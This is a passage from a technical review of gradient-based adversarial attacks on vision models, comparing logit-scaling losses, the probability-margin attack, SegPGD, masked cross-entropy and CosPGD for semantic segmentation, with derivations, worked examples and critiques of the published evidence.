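| CIFAR-10, extra unlabelled images | 61.60% | 60.47% | 60.67% | 59.73% | 59.70% | 59.53% |
| CIFAR-10, MMA | 47.69% | 48.66% | 48.69% | 47.24% | 47.05% | 39.76% |
| MNIST, adversarially trained | 93.06% | 93.19% | 93.63% | 93.08% | 93.07% | 90.85% |
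| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 32.16% | 32.24% | 32.80% | 30.06% | 30.08% | 29.22% |

Changing the loss made a large difference only on the neural-level-sets model, where the plain margin loss did slightly better than either version of MIFPE. On most other models, scaling lowered robust accuracy by between a fraction of a point and four points compared with cross-entropy. The MMA model's robust accuracy stayed more than seven points above the ensemble's figure with every loss, so its apparent robustness must have another cause. The conjugate-gradient attack had its largest lead on a different MMA-trained model, which suggests that a more varied search may help here.

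The theoretical factor added very little. T-MIFPE was stronger than MIFPE on 22 of the 30 models, but by at most 0.19 points. It was equal on six and weaker on the two ImageNet models. The step-size schedule had a larger effect on some models. With the linear schedule of the 2023 study, MIFPE left the ImageNet ResNet-50 with 29.60% accuracy, lower than either version achieved with the new cosine schedule. The figures for cross-entropy, margin loss and DLR are identical in the two studies despite the change of schedule, so Yu and colleagues probably reused the old results, which would make the comparison with those losses slightly uneven. They also tested only untargeted attacks, so the two targeted cases have no experimental support.

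### The probability-margin loss

Xie and colleagues change the balance between rivals without scaling the logits. Their probability-margin loss subtracts the true class's probability from that of the nearest rival:

$$L_{\mathrm{PM}} = p_{\max} - p_y, \qquad p_{\max} = \max_{i\neq y} p_i$$

The gradient of this loss is a weighted sum of two cross-entropy gradients:

$$\nabla_x L_{\mathrm{PM}} = p_y\,\nabla_x(-\log p_y) + p_{\max}\,\nabla_x(\log p_{\max})$$

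The first part lowers the true class's probability, and the second raises the nearest rival's. The nearest rival's logit has a weight of p_max(1 + p_y − p_max), while the logit of any other wrong class i has a weight of p_i(p_y − p_max). When the model is confident, the nearest rival's weight relative to the others is about twice what it is in cross-entropy. As p_max approaches p_y, the other weights fall to zero, so the attack concentrates on a single rival near the boundary, much as MIFPE does.

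But the loss does not prevent the gradient from vanishing. For logits of 20, 0 and −2, all its weights are below 5 × 10⁻⁹, and they become zero if the exponentials underflow. An attacker would still need to scale a very confident model's logits first.

Xie and colleagues tested the loss on the same 29 models as the alternating attack. Under PGD, it reduced robust accuracy more than cross-entropy, DLR and the margin loss did on every model, beating the best of the three by 0.03 to 1.56 percentage points. The average gain was about a quarter of a point on CIFAR-10 and 1.3 points on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and therefore many more possible wrong classes.

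MIFPE was even stronger than the probability margin loss on 28 of the 29 models when both used plain PGD. The exception was an ImageNet model that combines several classifiers, whose accuracy was 62.53% under MIFPE and 59.20% under the probability margin loss.

The full probability margin attack (PMA) adds a first stage. In the single-run version, PMA spends about 25 iterations only lowering p_y, then uses the complete loss for the remaining 75. Step sizes shrink within each stage. PMA lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 1.1 points more than plain PGD with the same loss, and was the strongest single attack on all 29 models. It came within 0.4 points of AutoAttack in about 3% of the running time. Part of this strength seems to come from changing the objective during the run, as with the alternating attack of Antoniou and colleagues.

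### Whether scaling steadies the direction

In their main experiments, none of these four studies measures how much the gradient's direction changes between iterations. Croce and Hein count zero entries. Yu and Xu calculate relative errors and track the gap between logits. The 2025 analysis derives bounds on the error within a single iteration, and Xie and colleagues compare robust accuracy.

One of Yu and Xu's results shows that scaling can help without making the direction steadier. With a single FGSM step, replacing cross-entropy with MIFPE lowered a model's accuracy from 79.83% to 49.76%. (They attribute the figures to the TRADES model, but the numbers match those for neural level sets.) A single-step attack has no earlier direction to reverse, so the whole 30-point drop must come from a better first gradient.

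Over many steps, scaling could make the gradient more or less stable. Suppose the logits change from 20, 0 and −2 to 20, −2 and 0, so the two rival classes swap places. Assume that the directions towards the two rivals are perpendicular, equally long and unchanged. In exact arithmetic, the cosine between the old and new gradients is 0.27 without scaling and 0.98 after division by 10, because the division makes the rivals' weights nearly equal, so swapping them changes the gradient little.

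Near the boundary, MIFPE often has the opposite effect. If the logits change from 10.5, 10 and 8 to 10.5, 8 and 10, multiplying them by 2, as MIFPE does here, lowers the cosine from 0.27 to 0.04. The attack may therefore change direction more sharply in its last iterations, when concentrating on the nearest rival is most useful.

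## Attacking many pixels at once: dominant pixels and weights that switch

Rescaling the logits changes how much each wrong class contributes to the gradient. In semantic segmentation, the gradient is also a sum over pixels, and the largest contributions often come from pixels that the model already misclassifies. Some attacks compensate by weighting correctly classified and misclassified pixels differently, but a pixel's weight then jumps whenever its prediction switches between right and wrong.

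### How wrong pixels come to dominate

For a single pixel, the derivative of cross-entropy with respect to the true class's logit has size 1 − p_y. Suppose an image has three pixels, and the model labels only the first correctly:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p_y | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.01 |
| Prediction | Correct | Wrong | Wrong |
| Cross-entropy loss | 0.11 | 0.92 | 4.61 |
| Share of total loss | 1.9% | 16.3% | 81.8% |
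| Size of true-class gradient | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.99 |
| Share of total gradient size | 5.9% | 35.5% | 58.6% |

Pixel 1 is the only one left to flip, yet it contributes only about 6% of the total. Segmentation attacks have this problem because they must keep changing the same image until they have flipped as many pixels as they can. Attacks on image classifiers avoid it because they can stop as soon as the model's one prediction is wrong.

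Croce and colleagues extend the comparison from the true class's logit to all K logits of a pixel. If u is the vector of those logits, the length of the cross-entropy gradient satisfies

$$\frac{K}{K-1}(1-p_y)^2 \;\le\; \lVert \nabla_u L_{\mathrm{CE}} \rVert_2^2 \;\le\; (1-p_y)^2 + (1-p_y)$$

The squared length is (1 − p_y)² plus the sum of the squared probabilities of the wrong classes. Those probabilities add up to 1 − p_y, and the sum of their squares is smallest when they are all equal, which gives the lower bound. The upper bound holds because squaring a probability cannot make it larger. Both bounds rise as p_y falls, so the pixels the model gets most badly wrong have the most influence.

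The upper bound is loose for confident pixels. The squares of the wrong-class probabilities sum to at most (1 − p_y)², so the gradient's squared length is at most 2(1 − p_y)². With the 21 classes of PASCAL-VOC, pixel 1's gradient has length at most 0.14, while pixel 3's has length at least 1.01, seven times as long.

However, these bounds apply to the logits. The input gradient also depends on how strongly each pixel's logits respond to the input, which can differ between pixels. The bounds therefore make it likely, but not certain, that wrong pixels dominate the input gradient.

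The imbalance grows as the attack fools more pixels. If every correct pixel has a p_y of 0.9 and every wrong one 0.01, the correct pixels supply 9% of the total gradient size when half the pixels are wrong, and only 1% when 90% are wrong.

Misclassified pixels can also reverse the attack's direction. Suppose raising one input value would make pixel 1 less confident but move pixel 3 back towards its true class, and the logits of both pixels respond equally strongly. The derivatives of their losses are then about +0.1 and −0.99, which add up to −0.89. The attack therefore lowers the value, which makes pixel 3 more wrong and pixel 1 harder to flip.

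Gu and colleagues looked for this dominance by plotting the losses of correctly and wrongly classified pixels at each iteration of an attack. They attacked an adversarially trained PSPNet, a common segmentation network, on PASCAL-VOC. Wrongly classified pixels accounted for most of the total loss, although the paper shows this only as a curve, without percentages.

A pixel's share of the loss tends to overstate its effect on a sign-based attack. If pixel 3's p_y falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, its loss doubles to 9.2, but its true-class gradient grows only from 0.99 to 0.9999. The loss has no upper limit, but the length of a pixel's logit gradient never exceeds √2.

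### SegPGD's weights and schedule

SegPGD, which Gu and colleagues introduced in 2022, changes how PGD adds up the pixel losses. Each iteration begins with a forward pass, after which the attack divides the pixels into those the model currently labels correctly, P^T, and those it labels wrongly, P^F. It then weights the two groups differently:

$$L = \frac{1-\lambda}{HW}\sum_{j\in P^T} L_j + \frac{\lambda}{HW}\sum_{k\in P^F} L_k, \qquad \lambda(t) = \frac{t-1}{2T}$$

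Here H and W are the image's height and width, t is the current iteration and T is the total number of iterations. The rest of each iteration is ordinary PGD. The attack splits the pixels again at each iteration, so a pixel can change groups.

At the first iteration, λ is 0 and only correct pixels count. It rises steadily towards 0.5, where both groups would have equal weight. The table shows the effect on the three pixels from the earlier example in a run of 100 iterations, assuming their probabilities stay the same.

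| Iteration | Weight of correct pixels | Weight of wrong pixels | Pixel 1's share of gradient size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| 26 | 0.875 | 0.125 | 31% |
| 51 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 16% |
| 76 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 9% |
| 100 | 0.505 | 0.495 | 6% |

Wrong pixels supply more than half of the total from iteration 13 onward, though their weight at that point is only 0.06. SegPGD therefore mostly delays their dominance rather than preventing it, at least when correct pixels are as confident as pixel 1.

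Under SegPGD's published schedule, the weight on wrong pixels rises during a run and the weight on correct pixels falls, but wrong pixels never have the larger weight. If wrong pixels come to dominate, it is because of their number and larger gradients. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), a study that benchmarks segmentation and detection models, describes SegPGD as scaling the loss of wrong pixels higher and that of correct pixels lower near the end of a run, which is true only relative to the start.

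The schedule also depends on the planned length of the run. At iteration 10, λ is 0.225 in a run of 20 iterations but 0.045 in a run of 100. The first 20 iterations of a longer run therefore differ from a complete run of 20, so a fair comparison at 20 iterations needs a separate run.

Gu and colleagues also tried a logarithmic and an exponential schedule. Halfway through, λ is 0.29 with the logarithmic schedule, 0.21 with the exponential one and 0.25 with the linear one. All three worked about equally well, so the exact shape of the curve seems to matter little.

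The SegPGD paper uses a convergence analysis to explain why SegPGD should beat PGD, but the analysis is an informal argument, not a proof. It argues that pixels the model gets wrong on the clean image will mostly stay wrong after one small step, so the first step can safely ignore them and focus on the others. For later steps, the analysis mainly restates that correct pixels have more weight. It measures progress by the share of misclassified pixels, because the total loss can rise without any new pixel becoming misclassified.

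A single-step version, SegFGSM, is a cleaner test of the first part of the argument. With only one iteration, λ is 0, so the attack uses only the correctly classified pixels. On all eight models that Gu and colleagues tested, SegFGSM reduced mIoU by 0.9 to 6.0 percentage points more than FGSM did. As with the single-step test of MIFPE, a steadier direction across steps cannot explain the gain, so it must come from removing the misclassified pixels' influence.

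### Why an attack cannot simply ignore wrong pixels

Gu and colleagues report that keeping λ at 0 throughout, to avoid wasting steps on wrong pixels, does not work well because pixels the attack has already flipped can become correct again after a few iterations.

A flipped pixel can return to its true class because all the predictions depend on one perturbation. When the attack stops counting a flipped pixel, the remaining correct pixels alone determine the next step. That step may push the flipped pixel further from its true class or back toward it. A pixel that has only just flipped needs little movement to return.

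A small constant λ has a similar weakness. Once most pixels are misclassified, the few that are still correct may outweigh some of the flipped ones at input values that affect both. SegPGD compromises by raising λ during the run. Early on, when there are few flipped pixels to lose, it concentrates on flipping new ones, and later it gives more weight to keeping pixels flipped.

Gu and colleagues compared their linear schedule for λ with constant values of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and with plain cross-entropy, and the schedule lowered mIoU the most. This is consistent with their explanation, but mIoU depends only on which pixels are wrong at the end of the attack, so it doesn't show whether the other pixels flipped and returned or never flipped.

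Dense Adversary Generation (DAG), an attack from 2017, is close to SegPGD with λ fixed at 0. As He, Zhang and colleagues (2023) describe it in *Transferable Attack for Semantic Segmentation*, DAG chooses a wrong class for each pixel and raises that class's logit relative to the true one, using only the pixels that are still classified correctly at each iteration. They ran DAG, SegPGD and PGD for ten iterations on six models, and DAG was the weakest and PGD the strongest on every model. On a DeepLabV3 model trained on PASCAL-VOC, the final mIoU was 12.7% with DAG, 11.3% with SegPGD and 9.4% with PGD.

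The less weight an attack gave to pixels that were already misclassified, the worse it did, as we would expect if those pixels were reverting to the correct class. But DAG also uses a different loss, and on the DeepLabV3 model its perturbations were typically only about half the size of PGD's, judging by the reported image quality. Either difference could explain why DAG was weak. SegPGD also did worse than PGD, which is harder to attribute to such differences and contradicts the results of Gu and colleagues.

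He and colleagues also found that SegPGD stopped improving after about ten iterations, which they attribute to gradients close to zero. Small gradients alone would not stop a sign-based attack. Steps that cancel each other could also be the cause, but the researchers did not test for this.

### Masked cross-entropy and its class-balanced form

Croce and colleagues nevertheless use a loss that ignores wrong pixels completely. Masked cross-entropy multiplies each pixel's loss by 1 if the prediction is correct and by 0 if it is wrong:

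$$L_{\mathrm{MCE}}(u,y) = \mathbf{1}\left[\arg\max_j u_j = y\right]\cdot L_{\mathrm{CE}}(u,y)$$

This is the same as SegPGD's loss with λ = 0, apart from the scale. The class-balanced form adds Croce and colleagues' weighting for attacks on mIoU, with N_y as the number of training pixels that belong to the true class:

$$L_{\mathrm{MCE\text{-}Bal}}(u,y) = \frac{1}{N_y}\,\mathbf{1}\left[\arg\max_j u_j = y\right]\cdot L_{\mathrm{CE}}(u,y)$$

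If the training images contain nine million road pixels and one million pedestrian pixels, a correct pedestrian pixel has nine times the weight of a correct road pixel. The factor 1/N_y is constant during the attack, but it makes the change at the decision boundary nine times larger for a pedestrian pixel than for a road pixel.

Masking stops wrong pixels from dominating, but the correct pixels still have unequal influence. A correct pixel with a p_y of 0.55 has a true-class gradient of 0.45, compared with 0.01 for one with a p_y of 0.99. Masked cross-entropy therefore gives the most weight to the pixels closest to flipping and little to those classified most confidently.

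*Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness* (2026) uses this order deliberately. Its attack, EroSeg, starts with pixels that the model labels correctly but with low confidence, which tend to lie near object edges, in complex textures or in small foreground objects. It then attacks more stable pixels as well, to overcome the model's ability to correct a pixel's label from its surroundings. EroSeg uses a weighted masked loss. If it reselects the low-confidence pixels at each iteration, their weights may jump at the confidence limit as well as at the decision boundary.

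Masking also causes a problem for APGD, which uses the loss to determine when to shrink its steps. With two classes, a pixel's masked loss rises from 0.11 to 0.69 as p_y falls from 0.9 to 0.5, then drops to 0 once the pixel is misclassified. A successful step can therefore lower the total loss, and APGD might respond by halving the step size and returning to an earlier image on which the pixel was still correctly classified.

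To avoid this, Croce and colleagues apply the mask only when they compute the gradient. APGD then presumably measures its progress by ordinary cross-entropy, which keeps rising after a pixel is misclassified. But misclassified pixels dominate that total, so they can still influence the step size and the choice of the best image, even though the mask removes them from the gradient.

### How one pixel can flip back and forth

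When a pixel crosses the decision boundary, its weight under masked cross-entropy changes from 1 to 0. Under SegPGD, it changes from 1 − λ to λ, a jump of

$$1 - 2\lambda(t) = 1 - \frac{t-1}{T}$$

In a run of 100 iterations, the jump is 1 at the start, 0.5 at iteration 51 and 0.01 at the end. It happens even when the logits barely move. If p_y falls from 0.501 to 0.499 in a two-class model, the pixel's cross-entropy gradient barely changes, but with a mask its contribution drops from about 0.5 to 0. Backpropagation treats the weight as a constant, so the gradient doesn't reflect the coming jump.

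An example with two pixels, two classes and one input value shows how this can trap an attack. A pixel's margin is its true-class logit minus the other logit. The margin starts at 0.2 for pixel A and 2 for pixel B, so both are initially classified correctly. Each upward step of 0.01 in the input value lowers A's margin by 0.4 and raises B's by 0.4. The table traces PGD with masked cross-entropy on this example. A pixel's contribution is, to first order, how much an upward step would change its term in the masked loss.

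| Iteration | Input value | p_y of A | p_y of B | A's contribution | B's contribution | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.55 (correct) | 0.88 (correct) | +0.18 | −0.05 | Up |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.45 (wrong) | 0.92 (correct) | 0 | −0.03 | Down |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.55 (correct) | 0.88 (correct) | +0.18 | −0.05 | Up |
| 4 | 0.51 | 0.45 (wrong) | 0.92 (correct) | 0 | −0.03 | Down |

At the first iteration, A has the larger gradient, so the input value rises and the model misclassifies A. The mask then removes A, leaving only B, whose gradient points the other way. The input value falls, the model classifies A correctly again, and the cycle repeats. The attack therefore fools the model on one pixel after an odd number of steps and on none after an even number.

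Plain cross-entropy avoids the cycle. At the second iteration, A would still contribute +0.22, which outweighs B's −0.03, so the input value would keep rising and A would stay misclassified. The switching weight reverses the sign of the summed gradient, since the gradients of the individual pixel losses change little between iterations.

SegPGD starts in the same cycle but later leaves it. A stays wrong once its weighted contribution exceeds B's, which in this example requires λ > 0.131. In a run of 100 iterations, A is wrong at every even-numbered iteration of the cycle, and iteration 28 is the first of these where λ is large enough. The input value then rises again instead of falling, and A stays wrong. In a run of ten iterations, this happens at iteration 4 because λ rises faster.

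Under the mask, pixels that have just become correct again are also among those with the most influence on the next step. When A returns, its p_y is only just above 0.5, so its gradient is nearly four times as large as that of the more confident B. Flipping such pixels again may not help the attack flip the confident ones.

Shrinking the step size makes the swings smaller but does not remove their cause. With steps a tenth as large, A would stay closer to the boundary but would still cross it, lose its weight and return. Saving the best image would preserve A's misclassification but would not help the attack make further progress.

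The cycle occurs only if the remaining correct pixels push the input in the opposite direction to the flipped one, and the flipped pixel is close enough to the boundary to become correct again. If A's margin had reached −2, for example, A would need more than five opposing steps to recover. In a real attack, other input values can also keep A wrong while this one changes.

Croce and colleagues use a similar idea to explain when masking should work. They conjecture that with a large perturbation budget, most flipped pixels end up far beyond the boundary and rarely return, so the attack can safely ignore them. With a small budget, many pixels stay near the boundary, so it matters more to keep some weight on the misclassified ones. They found masked cross-entropy relatively stronger at larger budgets, as the conjecture predicts, but they did not count how many pixels returned.

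### Where the evidence for oscillation stands

The case for this kind of oscillation is based mostly on reasoning. Gu and colleagues state as fact that ignored pixels can become correctly classified again, and cite earlier findings that small amounts of noise can undo an adversarial perturbation. Their own evidence is a comparison of final mIoU under different schedules. Croce and colleagues only warn that masking misclassified pixels creates a "danger of oscillations".

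Agnihotri and colleagues come closest to observing this oscillation. They measured growing changes in the input gradient during SegPGD runs, but say only that these could "potentially" lead to oscillation. They measured the gradient as a whole, so their results do not show whether the same pixels flip repeatedly. The jump in a pixel's weight when it flips also shrinks as SegPGD proceeds. If switching weights caused the growing changes, the number of pixels that switch, or their influence, would have to increase fast enough to make up for the smaller jumps.

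A direct test would record every pixel's prediction at each iteration and count how many pixels change from wrong to correct, and how many of those later become wrong again. The attack already computes these predictions, so the test would need no extra passes through the model. Repeating the test with plain cross-entropy would show how many of these changes the switching weights cause, since pixels can also become correct again when their neighbours' gradients outweigh their own.

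Matyasko and colleagues, by contrast, credit masked cross-entropy with more stable optimisation because its gradient is bounded on misclassified pixels. But the logit gradient of plain cross-entropy is bounded too, and a bound on the gradient's length does not stop its direction from reversing when pixels enter or leave the mask. They do not measure how much the direction changes. In their tests, masked cross-entropy had the best average rank for pixel accuracy among the five earlier losses, so any oscillation it causes does not prevent it from being a strong attack.

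## Smooth pixel weights: the CosPGD attack

CosPGD replaces the jump with a weight that falls gradually as a pixel's prediction moves away from the true class. Agnihotri and colleagues, who presented the attack at ICML 2024, argue that earlier attempts to spread an attack's effect over the whole image often made the optimisation less stable and therefore less efficient.

### One iteration of CosPGD

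For each pixel, CosPGD compares the softmax probabilities p with the label in "one-hot" form, a list of K numbers that is 1 for the true class and 0 for every other class. The pixel's weight is the cosine similarity between the two lists. Because the label has only one nonzero entry, the cosine reduces to

$$w = \frac{p_y}{\lVert p\rVert_2} = \frac{p_y}{\sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k^2}}$$

This cosine measures how close a prediction is to its label. It is unrelated to the successive-gradient cosine, which measures stability.

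An untargeted attack starts from the clean image plus noise within the ε ball. A forward pass gives the logits of every pixel, from which the attack computes each pixel's cross-entropy loss L_i and weight w_i. It then averages the weighted losses over the image:

$$L_{\cos} = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i=1}^{HW} w_i\, L_i$$

A backward pass gives the input gradient, and the sign step, projection and clipping are the same as in PGD. The weights need no extra pass through the model.

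Suppose a pixel's probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the first class is the true one. Its weight is 0.6/0.678, or 0.88, which reduces its loss from 0.51 to 0.45. If the probabilities are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 instead, the weight is 0.15, and the loss falls from 2.30 to 0.34. The misclassified pixel's loss is therefore more than four times the correct pixel's before weighting, but smaller than the correct pixel's afterward.

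In a targeted attack, CosPGD uses the attacker's chosen class as the label, and the weight becomes 1 − w. With two classes, a pixel with a target-class probability of 0.1 has a weight of 0.89, and one with a probability of 0.9 has a weight of 0.006. Pixels with a high target-class probability therefore contribute almost nothing to the loss, but their weight increases gradually if that probability falls.

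CosPGD's weights depend only on the current predictions, unlike SegPGD's. With a fixed step size and the same starting point, the first 20 iterations of a 100-step CosPGD attack are therefore identical to a 20-step attack.

CosPGD also works on models that predict quantities instead of classes, where a pixel has no right or wrong label to base a mask on. One example is optical flow, the horizontal and vertical movement of each pixel between two video frames. The attack turns both the prediction and the target into distributions, then compares them by cosine similarity as before.

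This conversion can lose information. With softmax, the result depends only on the difference between the two flow values. A predicted flow of (10, 10) and a target of no movement, (0, 0), therefore both become the distribution (0.5, 0.5). A targeted attack would then give the pixel a weight of zero even though its prediction is far from the target.

### Which pixels have the most influence

Agnihotri and colleagues say that an attack should focus on pixels where the model is more correct and pay less attention to those that it has already fooled. The cosine weight does follow that order. But a pixel's influence on the gradient also depends on its cross-entropy gradient, which is small when the model is confident and correct. If backpropagation treats the weight as a constant, the size of the true-class gradient in the two-class case is

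$$w\,(1-p_y) = \frac{p_y(1-p_y)}{\sqrt{p_y^2+(1-p_y)^2}}$$

This expression has the same value if p_y and 1 − p_y trade places.

| p_y | Cross-entropy gradient | Cosine weight | Weighted gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.010 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.099 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.354 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.099 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.010 |

CosPGD therefore concentrates on pixels near the decision boundary, whether the model classifies them correctly or not. A pixel that the model gets right with 99% confidence has as little influence as one that it gets wrong with 99% confidence.

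If each pixel in the earlier three-pixel example has only one rival class, cosine weights raise the one correctly classified pixel's share of the total gradient size from 5.9% to 22.5% and cut the most badly misclassified pixel's share from 58.6% to 2.3%. The remaining 75% comes from the middle pixel, which the model has just begun to misclassify.

The weights matter more as the attack succeeds. In the earlier example with 90% of pixels already wrong, the weights raise the correct pixels' combined share from about 1% to just over half.

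Matyasko and colleagues also criticise cross-entropy because attacks that use it have difficulty changing high-confidence pixels. The cosine weight never exceeds 1, so it cannot enlarge a confident pixel's gradient. It helps only by reducing the competing gradients from misclassified pixels.

### What happens at the decision boundary

If p_y falls from 0.51 to 0.49 in a two-class model, the cosine weight falls 4%, from 0.721 to 0.693, while a mask that excludes misclassified pixels drops from 1 to 0.

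This difference is enough to break the cycle in the earlier two-pixel example, where pixel B pushed pixel A back as soon as the mask removed A from the loss. The table shows the same attack with cosine weights, again treated as constants in backpropagation.

| Iteration | Input value | Margin of A | Weight of A | A's contribution | B's contribution | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.2 | 0.77 | +0.14 | −0.05 | Up |
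| 2 | 0.51 | −0.2 | 0.63 | +0.14 | −0.03 | Up |
| 3 | 0.52 | −0.6 | 0.48 | +0.12 | −0.02 | Up |
| 4 | 0.53 | −1.0 | 0.35 | +0.10 | −0.02 | Up |

A pixel keeps most of its weight just after it becomes misclassified, when a single opposing step could make it correct again. It loses weight only as its prediction moves away from the decision boundary.

Proposition 4.1 in the CosPGD paper expresses this smoothness as a bound on how much the weight can change when the prediction changes. The two-class case shows what kind of guarantee this is. If m is the pixel's margin, the true-class logit minus the other one, then

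$$w = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+e^{-2m}}}, \qquad \left|\frac{dw}{dm}\right| \le \frac{2}{3\sqrt{3}} \approx 0.385$$

If a step changes the margin by 0.1, the weight changes by less than 0.04. Larger steps can change the weight much more. If a pixel's margin goes from 2 to −2 in one iteration, its weight drops from 0.99 to 0.13, which is nearly as abrupt as switching a mask off.

More importantly, the proposition doesn't bound the change in the network's input gradient. Let g be the input gradient of one pixel's loss, and let primes mark the values at the next iteration. The change in that pixel's contribution has two parts:

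$$w'g' - wg = (w'-w)\,g' + w\,(g'-g)$$

The bound covers only the factor w′ − w. The second part would remain even if the weights were constant, because it depends on how the network responds to its input. That response can change suddenly, for example when ReLU units switch on or off.

A small change in weight can still cause a large change in direction. For example, one group of pixels might contribute +3.0 to the gradient at an input value while another contributes −2.9. The sum is positive, so the attack raises the value. If the first group's weights fall by 5%, its contribution drops to 2.85, the sum becomes negative and the full-size sign step reverses. Smooth weights do prevent the sudden loss of a pixel's whole contribution at the boundary.

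### If backpropagation differentiates the weight

The weight depends on the predictions, so it changes with the input. An implementation can treat it as a constant during backpropagation, as the calculations so far do, or differentiate it along with the loss. Agnihotri and colleagues call the scaling "smooth and fully differentiable", which permits either choice. The documentation for their released package lists the weighting function's arguments but does not specify how backpropagation treats the weight.

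The choice makes a large difference. If the implementation differentiates the weight, each pixel's gradient has an additional term:

$$\nabla_x (wL) = w\,\nabla_x L + L\,\nabla_x w$$

The first term makes the pixel's prediction more wrong. The second increases the pixel's weight, which generally makes the prediction more correct. This second effect is strongest when the loss L is large.

The consequences follow from the formula, although the calculation below is not from the CosPGD paper. With two classes, the quantity that the attack maximises for each pixel is

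$$wL = \frac{-p_y \ln p_y}{\sqrt{p_y^2+(1-p_y)^2}}$$

It is 0.49 at p_y = 0.5, reaches its peak of 0.51 near p_y = 0.415, and falls to 0.25 at p_y = 0.1. Setting the derivative to zero gives the condition for the peak:

$$-(1-p_y)\ln p_y = p_y^2+(1-p_y)^2$$

Below the peak, the attack would push p_y back up, leaving the pixel misclassified but close to the boundary, where the gradients of other pixels could easily make it correct again.

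In the two-pixel example, A has just flipped at the second iteration, and its contribution would be only +0.02, compared with −0.03 from B. The input value would fall, A would become correct, and the attack would enter the same cycle as under masked cross-entropy, even though the weight is smooth.

The problem is worse with more classes. For any given p_y, the product is largest when the wrong classes share the remaining probability equally. With the 21 classes of PASCAL-VOC, the product peaks when p_y is about 0.19 and each other class has a probability of about 0.04. The true class is still the most probable at that point, so the loss is greatest on a pixel that the model classifies correctly.

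An attack built on this loss would have trouble reducing mIoU to near zero, but CosPGD did so in the original tests. Those results are easier to explain if the implementation held the weight constant. In that case, the weight's differentiability doesn't affect the gradient, and the useful property is its continuity.

### The stability experiment

Agnihotri and colleagues argue that SegPGD's split into correctly and incorrectly classified pixels makes the gradient's direction fluctuate, which slows convergence. To test the attacks' stability, they ran PGD, SegPGD and CosPGD for 100 iterations each on DeepLabV3, a segmentation network, using a subset of the PASCAL VOC 2012 validation images. They recorded how the image gradients changed between iterations.

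One plot shows the absolute difference between successive gradients. The difference was larger for PGD, grew during the run for SegPGD and stayed stable for CosPGD. The other shows changes in the gradient's direction, which were fewer for CosPGD than for PGD or SegPGD.

Only the absolute-difference plot depends on the scale of the loss, and the weights alone could produce all three of its patterns. When 90% of pixels are wrong, as in the earlier example, the total size of the true-class gradients is nearly 50 times larger under PGD than under CosPGD. Under SegPGD, this total grows about eightfold between iterations 11 and 100 because the weight on wrong pixels rises from 0.05 to 0.495. These totals are only a rough guide to the length of the input gradient, but they make the plot weak evidence that CosPGD is steadier.

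The direction plot does not have this weakness, so it is the better evidence that CosPGD had a steadier gradient, at least for this network and subset of images.

This does not show that smooth weights made CosPGD's gradient more stable. PGD gives every pixel a weight of 1 at every iteration, so its weights are steadier than CosPGD's, yet its gradient changed direction more. Removing the jump in pixel weights could explain why CosPGD's gradient was more stable than SegPGD's, but not why it was more stable than PGD's. The difference from PGD must come from something else, such as the different pixels that CosPGD emphasises or the different images that each attack reaches along the way.

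### Results in the original tests

In one of the original comparisons, 100 iterations of PGD reduced mIoU to 6.79%, compared with 2.69% for SegPGD and close to 0% for CosPGD. A gap of a few points between such low scores can correspond to a large difference in the number of correct pixels. For example, if a model gives every pixel the same label out of 21, and that class covers 70% of the test set, it labels 70% of pixels correctly but has an mIoU of only 3.3%.

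One image from the DeepLabV3 tests shows a similar failure. After 40 iterations, PGD and SegPGD had changed most of the predicted labels to a class already present in the image, so the region that belonged to that class remained correct. Only CosPGD changed that region's labels too, to a third class. Agnihotri and colleagues take this as a sign that CosPGD produces more balanced errors over the image, which was one of its main aims.

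The cosine weight may explain this, because it gives the remaining correct region a much larger share of the gradient than plain cross-entropy does. SegPGD also favours correct pixels, but this preference weakens during the run. This explanation depends on which pixels the attack emphasises, so it would apply even if all three gradients were equally steady.

CosPGD also did best in tests on SegFormer, a transformer-based segmentation network. The tests used ADE20K, a dataset of varied indoor and outdoor scenes, and covered several perturbation budgets and iteration counts. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* later described CosPGD as the state of the art for pixel-wise prediction, although other tests contradict the original ranking of segmentation attacks.

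With only three iterations, SegPGD also reversed the ranking of models by robustness. A weak test can therefore rank models wrongly as well as overstate their robustness. For example, a short test will favour a model that resists the first few iterations well but soon fails over one that loses accuracy early and then holds out, while a longer test will reverse that order. A stronger attack reduces this risk if it reaches the later stage in fewer iterations, but the only way to check is to run it for longer.

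For optical flow, Agnihotri and colleagues ran targeted attacks on RAFT, a network that estimates movement between video frames, using the KITTI 2015 validation set. The target was zero movement at every pixel. They measured success by the average distance between the predicted and target flow vectors, so a lower value means a stronger attack. They compared PGD and CosPGD after 5 and 40 iterations, and CosPGD brought the prediction significantly closer to the target than PGD did.

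This result supports using the attack beyond classification, but it provides little evidence about jumps at a decision boundary, because optical flow has no such boundary and PGD's weights were already constant. The gain must come from directing the attack towards pixels that are still far from the target, or from another effect of the changed loss.

Agnihotri and colleagues also used the attacks for adversarial training. They trained UNet segmentation networks with a ConvNeXt backbone on PASCAL VOC 2012 and attacked them for 100 iterations. In the examples they show, the model trained with CosPGD still produced reasonable outlines of objects, while the SegPGD-trained model did much worse under both attacks. They conclude that CosPGD makes adversarial training more stable. Here "stable" refers to the trained model's predictions, so the examples are not evidence about the direction of the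 input gradient.

The limitations listed in Appendix E of the CosPGD paper are common to white-box attacks. CosPGD needs the model's gradients, and its untargeted form also needs the correct label of every pixel. Many benchmarks withhold these labels for their test images, so researchers have to run the untargeted attack on validation images. A targeted attack doesn't need the correct labels because the attacker chooses the target labels.

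### Weights based on uncertainty

A continuous weight does not have to use the true label. Maag and Fischer (2023), in *Uncertainty-weighted Loss Functions for Improved Adversarial Attacks on Semantic Segmentation*, give more weight to pixels about which the model is uncertain, since a small perturbation is more likely to flip them. Their loss is

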